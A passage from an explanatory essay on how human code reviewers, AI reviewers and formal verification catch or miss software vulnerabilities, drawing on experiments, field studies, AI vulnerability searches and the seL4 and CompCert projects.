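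The SQL injection and the unchecked number have the same cause, and a similar check would fix both. Yet 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Those who found the SQL injection often said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. The unchecked number has no well-known example, so reviewers had to work out for themselves what an attacker could do with it.

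The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw in their code, and 45 of those 60 had reviewed the code with the unchecked number.

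Many of those who succeeded on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had at first been "looking mainly for good programming practices". But everyone received the warning, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of reading the code twice.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants found in the first review and nobody reported in the second. Finding it had no statistically significant association with finding the vulnerability, so it doesn't seem to have distracted many people. It did mislead some, though. Among participants who missed the unchecked number, there were eight mentions of mistaking the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

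### What an instruction changes

A second experiment gave different instructions to different people, which makes the effect of an instruction much easier to see. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) assigned 150 participants to four groups, which all reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it hashed stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

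| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |
| All groups | 150 | 37% | 53% |

The overall figures of 37% and 53% are of little use for judging ordinary code review, because more than three quarters of the participants were told to look for security problems. The first row is closer to what happens when a reviewer is just asked to read a change.

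Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The three instructed groups together found 54% of the flaws they could have found, and the uninstructed group found 12%, so the instruction multiplied the share of flaws found by about four and a half.

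The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws and the short one had only items relevant to the code. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The checklists may also have had little to add once people knew to look for security problems.

Participants' own explanations suggest that the instruction directed their attention to the right things without making them more careful or better informed. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password most often said they had been looking at other things (nine mentions). Among those who missed it with only the instruction, this reason came up once. But reviewers in each group mentioned overlooking the line six times and lacking the necessary knowledge four times. The one uninstructed person who found the logged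 password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

Lack of knowledge was the main reason people gave for missing MD5, with or without the instruction. A reader who doesn't know that MD5, a method for protecting passwords, is broken won't spot the flaw by reading more slowly. By contrast, the two security engineers who piloted the task found both flaws.

These results weaken the argument that software's record counts against verifying AI, because many flaws may have survived review by people who weren't looking for them. But more than half of the people who knew they should look for security problems still missed a password in a log file, in code short enough to read in a few minutes. It is also unclear whether the instruction would still work so well if reviewers received it with every change.

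### What reviewers look for at work

Developers don't usually seem to have security in mind when they review code at work. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182. Nine respondents mentioned security when asked what kinds of problem they look for, but when later asked about it directly, 111 said they always consider it.

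Both answers could be partly true, since someone can care about security and still list readability and correctness first. But the 2022 experiment suggests the unprompted answer is the better guide to what people notice. Employers may add to the problem. In the survey, 126 people said their company or project expects developers to ensure security, but about two thirds said it provides no security training, and 122 said they get no recognition for secure reviews.

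Security defects rarely come up in records of real reviews. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 432,585 review comments from two projects of OpenStack, which makes software for running cloud services, and two of Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They searched for words such as "overflow" and "attack", then read the 20,995 comments that matched. Of these, 614 concerned security defects, or about one in 700 of all the comments collected.

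This share doesn't measure what fraction of vulnerabilities reviewers catch. If very few changes contain a vulnerability, even perfect reviewers will rarely mention one. The search would also miss comments that used none of the chosen words. But the share does mean that most reviewers get little practice discussing security flaws and little feedback on the ones they miss.

Developers don't always fix the flaws that reviewers find, either. Of the 539 defects that reviewers pointed out, developers left about 30% unresolved. Where the discussion gave a reason, the most common was that the defect wasn't worth fixing at the time, and the next most common was that the developer and the reviewer disagreed. Developers resolved 81% of the defects for which the reviewer proposed a specific solution and 60% of those that the reviewer only pointed out. Part of that gap may exist because reviewers can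 more easily propose solutions for defects that are easy to fix.

### Large changes and faults that lie between parts

Reviewers catch some types of flaw far more often than others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, the open-source basis for the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops.

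| Type of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Parts that run at the same time interfere with each other (race condition) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a block of memory | 65 | 17 |
| Letting someone do what they have no permission to do | 8 | 58 |
| Using input without checking it properly | 9 | 72 |
| Using memory or another resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

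The totals don't mean that reviewers catch 58% of security defects. The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for certain words and the missed ones in a list of bugs that developers fixed later, so the size of each group depends partly on how they searched. Neither group includes defects that reviewers missed and nobody has found since. The differences between types of defect are still large enough to be informative, although the choice of search words may exaggerate some of them.

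Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer must understand. A reviewer can often see that a program fails to release memory by reading a few lines. To notice that a program uses memory after releasing it, the reviewer may need to know when another part of the program releases it. In Heartbleed, a case of unchecked input, the faulty line looked harmless unless the reader asked where the stated length had come from.

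A flaw can also come from the way two pieces of code interact, even when each is reasonable on its own. Suppose a function copies a name into a space of 64 characters without checking its length. This is safe as long as the only code that calls the function limits names to 50 characters. Years later, someone adds a feature that calls the same function with names of any length. The review tool highlights only what changed, so the reviewer sees an ordinary call to a function that has always worked and has no particular reason to open the old file. Developers in Braz and Bacchelli's survey described this difficulty, and some added that they can't easily check libraries written by other people, because that code isn't part of the review.

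Some types of flaw appear easy to catch in one study and hard in another. Chromium OS reviewers caught most of the race conditions in the sample, but Qu, in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, found that race conditions in Linux lasted five years on average, more than twice as long as bugs in general. Both findings can be true if reviewers catch the race conditions visible in a few lines and those they miss are unusually hard to find.

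Of the factors Paul and colleagues measured, the number of directories (folders of code) a change touched best distinguished the reviews that missed a defect from those that caught one. Changes that touch many directories also tend to have more files and more lines, so it's unclear from the study which of these makes defects harder to catch. Reviewers did better when the review took longer. They also did better on bug fixes, perhaps because a known bug made them more careful.

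General experience did little to help reviewers find flaws. In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a security defect, possibly because they were tired, had less time for each review, or received harder changes. In both experiments with planted flaws, years of professional experience made no significant difference, but people who said they think about vulnerabilities when they write code were more likely to find some of the flaws.

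Familiarity with the specific code seems to matter more. Chromium OS reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it. Qu found that Linux developers who fixed their own bugs did so after 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years when someone else fixed them. Part of that difference is probably because authors are most likely to still be working on their code in the first few months, so the bugs they fix themselves are mostly recent.

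### Reviewing code that AI wrote

When an AI system writes code, there may be no person who knows it well. The code may reach review before anyone has read it closely, and the reviewer may not read it closely either. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers trusted AI-written code too much, skipped critical review, and rated it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a test in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better.

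If these findings hold for current models, reviewers miss flaws mainly for the same reason as in the experiments on human-written code, which is that they believe the code is safe and so don't look hard for vulnerabilities. Telling them to look might help here too, but the 2022 experiment used only human-written code.

AI also changes how much code there is to review. If a team produces five times as much code and spends the same number of hours on review, each line gets a fifth of the attention. Reviewers may also lose the benefit of knowing the author. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work, perhaps because they knew what mistakes to expect. People can learn an AI model's habits too, but may have to start again when a new model replaces it.

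### Adding reviewers

A project can try to make up for missed flaws by adding reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, and they work independently. The chance that five reviewers all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With nine reviewers it falls to about 4%.

It may be more efficient to give fewer people a clearer task. At the rates in the 2022 experiment, two reviewers told to look for security problems would have a 71% chance of finding the logged password between them. Matching that would take about 40 reviewers without the instruction. The estimate of 40 is very rough because only one uninstructed reviewer found the flaw, but the advantage would be large even if the true rate for uninstructed reviewers were several times higher.

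The calculation becomes much less favourable when some flaws are harder to find than others. In each row of this table, a single reviewer finds 30% of all flaws on average:

| Chance that a reviewer finds a flaw | Missed by 1 reviewer | Missed by 5 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every flaw | 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% for half the flaws, 10% for the rest | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| 60% for half the flaws, 0% for the rest | 70% | 51% | 50% |

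In the last row, the reviewers share a complete blind spot, so they won't find more than half of the flaws, however many reviewers there are. The middle row is more like the experiments, in which people found the SQL injection about three times as often as the unchecked number. If five people have already missed a flaw, it is probably one of the hard ones, so the sixth will probably miss it too. Differences in skill between reviewers don't have this effect if the project picks reviewers at random, because each new person then has the same average chance of finding a given flaw.

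Linus's Law works well for flaws that each new reader has a fair chance of seeing. A reader who hadn't considered that integers have a maximum size had almost no chance of seeing the midpoint fault in binary search.

Reviewers may also put in less effort because they expect others to catch what they miss. One participant in the 2022 experiment who overlooked the use of MD5 wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If every reviewer assumes this, they can all approve a change without anyone having checked its security.

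In the Chromium OS data, the number of reviewers had no significant effect on whether they caught a defect. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite several other field studies that link more reviews and reviewers to safer software, but also one of the Chromium browser that contradicts them. Such studies are hard to interpret because projects may assign more reviewers to riskier code, which would make extra reviewers look useless or harmful even when they help.

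### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two independent reviews can also give an estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 10 flaws in a program and a second finds 8, including 4 of the first reviewer's 10. This suggests that the second reviewer's recall is 40%. If so, the 8 flaws are 40% of the total, and the program has 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the reviewers have found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain.

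The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers work independently. If one has read the other's report, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If they divide the work, so that one looks for memory faults and the other for weak encryption, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.
- All flaws are equally easy to find, or at least the ones that are easy for one reviewer are not also the easy ones for the other.
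- Both reviewers examine the same version of the program.
- Someone has removed the false alarms and can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

Even when all of this is true, small numbers make the result unstable. An overlap of 5 instead of 4 would halve the estimated number of remaining flaws to 3, out of a total of 16. An overlap of 3 would double it to about 12, out of a total of about 27.

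The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is the least realistic, and it usually makes the result too optimistic. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and each of two reviewers has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 12 flaws, and about 5 are on both lists, so together they find about 19. The formula estimates a total of about 28. The reviewers would conclude that about 9 flaws remain, when the real number is about 21.

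A small overlap between the flaws two reviewers find is a warning that they have probably missed many others. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have found nearly everything or just noticed the same easy flaws. If two people reviewed a program containing the standard binary search and found exactly the same flaws, the estimate of remaining flaws would be zero, even if both had missed the overflow bug in the midpoint calculation.

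## What AI reviewers find in software, and what they miss

Adding human reviewers helps little if they all overlook the same things. An AI reviewer might overlook different things, and it can read far more code than a person. In 2026, AI models found serious flaws that people had missed for years or decades, including the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II. These finds don't show how much the models missed. To measure that, researchers need to test the models on code with known flaws.

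### How an AI search works

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched widely used programs for unknown flaws:

1. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet may get a 5.
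2. Many copies of the model each take a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, so that they don't all report the same flaw.
3. Each copy reads the code, forms a suspicion about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it, repeating this as often as necessary.
4. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates the problem.
5. Another copy judges whether each reported flaw is real and important.
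6. Security professionals check the most severe reports before Anthropic sends them to the program's maintainers.

The researchers gave the model one paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model then found almost all of the flaws without human help.

Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory faults, partly because these are easy to confirm. A standard tool detects when a running program uses memory it shouldn't, so a false report fails the test. When an earlier Anthropic model reported 112 flaws in Firefox, all 112 were real. People can check a demonstration of a flaw without following the model's reasoning, which makes these very good conditions for assisted evaluation. No comparable tool can detect when a website shows an invoice to the wrong customer, because that depends on who is supposed to see it.

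Human checkers also usually gave flaws the same severity rating as the model did. Across 198 reports, the two ratings matched exactly 89% of the time and were within one level of each other 98% of the time.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

The oldest flaw from this search had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The receiving computer reports the ranges of data it has, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start, which was normally harmless. A later step would crash if it added a gap just after the program had deleted the only one on the list. But that seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to be both below the old gap and above all the data received so far.

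The number could pass both tests because OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting 32-bit integers. This works when the positions are close together, as they are in ordinary traffic, but the result can overflow when they are very far apart. Similarly, you can't tell from a clock face alone whether three o'clock comes before or after nine.

A reviewer who noticed either the missing check or the later step could reasonably have dismissed it, because they are dangerous only in combination with the overflow. Randomly generated traffic would also rarely meet all the conditions at once.

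The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Luck may have played a large part. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, a second search of the same size would have a 37% chance of missing it.

FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video, had a 16-year-old flaw in how it handles slices, the pieces into which it splits each video frame. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. Each entry is a 16-bit number that starts at the highest possible value, 65,535, to show that the part doesn't belong to a slice yet. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but if a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg then treats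 parts that belong to no slice as parts of that one.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. A test can catch it only by running the line with a value that breaks it, and a fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary videos is very unlikely to produce a frame with more than 65,000 slices. The choice of 65,535 dates from 2003, but it only became a vulnerability in 2010, when a developer reorganized the code. A reviewer could have caught it then only by connecting the change with a decision made seven years earlier. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to use in a serious attack.

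These cases make it harder to blame old flaws on neglect alone, especially the case of FFmpeg, which is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. But as with EDK II, we don't know how closely anyone had studied the faulty lines.

### The PHP flaws, which people had partly found

On 21 October 2026, the developers of the programming language PHP released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, and some, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until their owners could install the fixes. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both flaws had existed for decades and that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model.

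A PHP developer had already seen the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem that Quarkslab had found in an audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP could leave half-finished data behind when it ran out of memory, and later treat that data as valid. The developers suspected that attackers could exploit this but found no concrete way to do it. They worked out several possible fixes, each with serious drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation calls a structural failure.

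On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attack was possible, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The security team then made fixing it their top priority. The new research mainly proved that a known problem was dangerous. Proving this takes a different skill from noticing a flaw, and it mattered more here because suspicion had not been enough to get the flaw fixed.

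Calif was auditing PHP as part of a programme that OpenAI runs with outside security firms, so both reports may have relied on similar models. That would make their arrival on the same day less of a coincidence. Earlier in the year, the Foundation also had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos. Since the fix became urgent only in August, that scan apparently either missed the flaw or didn't show how serious it was.

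### How many known flaws AI reviewers find

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 265 real vulnerabilities from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For each vulnerability, the researchers found the change that introduced it and gave a model that change and the rest of the project's code, with no hint about what was wrong. The model had no access to the internet or the project's later history. It got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the vulnerability.

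| Model | Flaws found | Recall | Estimated cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 75% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 56% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32% | $3.33 |
| At least one of the eight | 242 | 91% | |

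Differences among the top four are not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers, including its own, but a second AI judge agreed with 97% of its verdicts on the reports that contained findings. Some models may have seen the fixes during training, but Yang and colleagues found no clear difference between flaws fixed before and after the models' training data ended.

Developers had accepted all 265 changes into their projects, so the flaws in them had got past people, and the best models found about three quarters of those flaws. This doesn't show that the models are better reviewers overall, because the set excludes flaws that people caught before accepting a change, and the models might have missed some of those. It also excludes flaws that nobody has found yet, which may be harder to find.

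*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on a harder task, searching whole projects instead of one change. Two general AI agents, running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 60% and 59% of 110 known flaws in C and C++ programs. CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, found 14%, and two other conventional tools found none. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) reports similar results for a different collection of flaws, of which the best conventional tool found 10.8%.

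### Flaws that are hard for people are often hard for AI

The two agents found 74% of the cases in which a program failed to release memory, but only 38% of those in which it used memory after releasing it. Human reviewers of Chromium OS had the same difficulty to a greater degree.

Like people, models seem to have trouble when they must connect several parts of a program. In the test by Yang and colleagues, models found on average about 70% of the flaws whose cause lay in one file, but less than 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. They also found nearly three quarters of memory faults but only about half of logic errors, in which the program does the wrong thing without misusing memory.

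In 68% of the misses in that test, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. One nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program pointing to memory that it would later release. All eight models reported something in the right file, but four reported that the memory would never be released, and the GPT models reported a logic error. A developer who investigates a report like this might find the real flaw, or might see that the described problem doesn't exist and close the report.

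AI reviewers can find many more flaws when they have information about the project. Large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and an agent that doesn't recognize them can't detect a missing release. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in a file of more than 17,000 lines that both agents missed for this reason. When the researchers gave the agents a complete list of these functions, recall for this type of flaw rose from 68% to 90% for one agent and from 80% to 96% for the other. Someone has to supply the list, but that takes much less work than reviewing the whole project.

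### False alarms and OpenAI's reviewer

High recall is less useful if most reports are wrong. Only about a third of the two agents' warnings in the C and C++ test matched a known flaw, although some of the others may have been real but unrecorded flaws. Li and colleagues also ran AI-based and conventional tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false alarms, though the best tool's rate was only 9% in C and C++ programs. An AI agent labelled most of the warnings, and people checked a sample.

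Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, but they did give the models a second version of each change with the flaw repaired. Grok 4.6 reported only 4% fewer problems in the repaired versions, and GPT-5.6 sol reported 31% fewer. The models clearly report many problems besides the flaw, and this test can't show how many of them are real.

OpenAI chose to give up some recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automated reviewer that checks every proposed code change at the company. They argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. The reviewer should therefore make a comment only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

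(chance that it is right × cost saved) > cost of checking it + (chance that it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes, and catching a real bug saves two hours. The comment is worth checking if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save 100 hours, a 0.5% chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs may therefore leave out warnings about serious vulnerabilities that are unlikely to be right but still worth checking. OpenAI lets each project adjust the balance between false alarms and missed bugs through written instructions.

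Giving the reviewer access to the whole project and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive.

These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure accuracy. A developer may change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a correct comment about something minor. The figures also leave out bugs that the reviewer didn't mention. Trębacz and colleagues report a drop in the number of accepted changes that later needed bug fixes, but they don't say how large it was. They warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

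### Do AI systems share blind spots?

Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. If the models' errors were unrelated, all eight would miss the same flaw about once in 5,400 cases, so the test would probably not have included even one such flaw. The top four models found 241 flaws between them, and the other four added only one.

Capture-recapture can also badly underestimate how many flaws AI reviewers have missed. GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, 144 of which GPT-6 sol also found. The formula estimates a total of 202 × 148 / 144, or about 208 flaws. The two models found 206 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about two, but they missed 59. A company that reviewed its code with both models and treated them as independent would think it had found nearly every flaw.

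The models may share these misses because they learned from much of the same text and code and so have similar weaknesses, or because some flaws are hard for any reviewer to find, even one of a completely different kind. More effort helped with some of the 23. A security-focused setup from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 5.5 at about ten times the usual cost, completed the test for 22 of them and found six. Each of those six reports listed more than a dozen findings, so a person would have had to pick out the right one.

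A model would be a more worrying reviewer if it were especially bad at finding faults in its own work. Trębacz and colleagues tested a reviewer on known bugs in code written by people and in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in the human-written code. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code when they limited its reasoning.

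Blind spots shared by the writer and the reviewer could explain this, but bugs in AI-written code may just be subtler, because the coding agent has already avoided the obvious ones. The test may also understate the problem. Its known bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so it left out any bug that both generations of reviewer overlook. A clearer experiment would have two unrelated models each review both its own code and the other's. If each did worse on its own code, the difficulty of the bugs couldn't explain it.

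The gap is smaller in everyday use. Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both. But these percentages only cover comments the reviewer made, so they can't rule out that it misses the same problems Codex does.

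### When AI writes the fix

AI systems can also write fixes, but the fixes often fail. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a study called FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The password-management company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 fixes for each of six vulnerabilities. It left out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, and analysed the other 6,080:

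- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and did no other damage.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed something else about the program, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

More than a third of the working fixes were fragile because they blocked one route to the dangerous code instead of making that code safe. One program evaluated user input as code, and the models often fixed it by filtering out certain characters. Replacing the evaluator with one that can't do anything dangerous would have been better.

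The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, in which a complete fix needed changes in several places. They also chose vulnerabilities less than two months old so that the models could not have learned the fixes in training, as Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains in Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The results are therefore not comparable with Li and Paxson's finding that about 7% of security fixes in general were incomplete.

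Bad information explains only part of the failure rate. The overall figure includes attempts in which the researchers gave the models wrong information about the cause or the fix, and 15% of these succeeded. With carefully checked information, the success rate was still only 31%. After publication, critics told 1Password that its limits on cost and tools may have made the models perform worse. Newer models may also do better.

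Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, so a clean fix cost around $10 on average, counting the failures. That is very cheap if the user can tell which attempt is clean, but doing so takes expert time, which the estimate leaves out. When asked for comment, Anthropic said that AI now writes fixes faster than people can verify them, and recommended checking fixes by running them and having experts make the final decision.

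### The load on maintainers

The first AI-generated vulnerability reports sent to maintainers were often worthless. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer shows one describing a crash that never happened in a function that doesn't exist. He stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 because the money attracted too many bad ones.

Since then, the reports to curl have become much better, but there are more of them, and a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one. Stenberg says each takes hours to days. Many describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability. He thinks AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding what matters for security. Many reports are duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code. The reports rarely include a fix, but a confirmed vulnerability is usually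 quick to fix.

Other organizations still receive many bad reports. Google's reward programme stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the company's own open-source products after invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI contributions affected large projects most, and that those projects' maintainers were most concerned about burnout, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

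PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October 2026. In the same period, while trying to fix the two most serious flaws, the team also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each of those reports took four hours, together they took ten weeks of one person's working time.

The companies that run AI searches can take on some of this work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promises that security engineers will review AI findings first and help write fixes. Anthropic also has professionals check its most severe findings, which protects maintainers but slows the process. By April 2026, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. PHP's team now uses AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and works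 on every fix.

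## How reliable formally verified software has been

People have to check the flaws that AI reviewers report, and they have little idea how many the reviewers missed. A mathematical proof can rule out the flaws it covers, because it applies to every run of the program. Researchers have been proving properties of substantial programs for more than 15 years, long enough for others to look for faults in the results.

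### What a machine-checked proof contains

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe in *seL4* (2009). A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can affect every other program on the machine. seL4's designers kept it very small by leaving jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly for the processor.

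The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each operation does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs.

For example, the scheduler decides which program runs next. In the abstract specification, it picks any program that is ready to run, or lets the machine idle. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays. The researchers proved that every step of the C code matches a step the executable specification allows, and that every step the executable specification allows matches one the abstract specification allows. They assumed nothing about how programs running on the kernel behave, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

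Much of the work went into invariants, which are statements that stay true as the kernel runs. One might be that if entry A in a list points forward to entry B, then B points back to A. The team proved more than 150 invariants by showing that no operation in the kernel breaks them. The invariants guarantee, for instance, that nothing still refers to a piece of memory when the kernel reuses it. Human and AI reviewers often miss leftover references like these because the cause is in a distant part of the program, but a proof has to cover every part.

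If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and can't be taken over with a buffer overflow or a malformed request. But the proof can't show more than the specification requires. On its own, the abstract rule for the scheduler would allow a kernel that always idled. Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's remark that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs can't occur in it.

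### What people still have to trust

| Trusted part | What the 2009 proof took for granted |
|---|---|
| Specification | It describes what users want from the kernel |
| Proof checker | The proof assistant Isabelle accepts only valid proofs |
| Compiler | GCC correctly translates the C code into machine instructions |
| Hardware | The processor and its memory work as documented |
| Unverified code | The assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct |

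*HYDRA* (2017), which describes a security system built on seL4, lists two more assumptions: that devices able to write directly to memory are trustworthy or switched off, and that nobody can learn secrets by timing the kernel. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks later used timing to extract data from protected memory.

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Isabelle can write out a proof for a small, independent checker to confirm, so a fault in Isabelle itself need not matter. A compiler is much larger and harder to check, but the team later removed the need to trust it by proving that the kernel's machine instructions match the C code, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. According to *It's Time* (2016), seL4 also has a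 sound analysis of the longest time its operations can take on one type of processor.

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out, though, that the small seL4 kernel leaves complex parts such as memory management to other software, which its proof doesn't cover. A device built on seL4 can still fail because of a faulty driver or application, although the kernel limits what that program can reach.

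### What the seL4 proof found

The project also shows how much ordinary use can miss. Before the team began proving the C code in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects, and programmers had started to adapt it to another type of processor. This work uncovered 16 defects, and the proof then uncovered another 144. Use had therefore found only 10% of the defects the team eventually knew about. The kernel was new, and more years of use would have found more.

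Most of the 144 bugs were simple. People had made typing errors, misread the specification, or changed something in one place and not in another. For example, the interrupt controller returns the value 255 when no interrupt is pending. Most of the code tested for this value, but one line tested for zero instead. Many of these slips could crash the kernel or create a vulnerability.

Klein and colleagues wrote that fixes for implementation bugs, a common kind of change, no longer occur after verification. Their theorem implies this, but the proof was new when they wrote it. Better evidence comes from outsiders who tried to break verified software.

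### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler for C. Its developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning as they translate it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers for three years with a tool called Csmith:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that has only one correct result.
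2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. The computer runs each translation and compares the results.
4. If one result differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong.

This vote among compilers works only if they rarely make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, but AI code reviewers miss many of the same flaws as each other.

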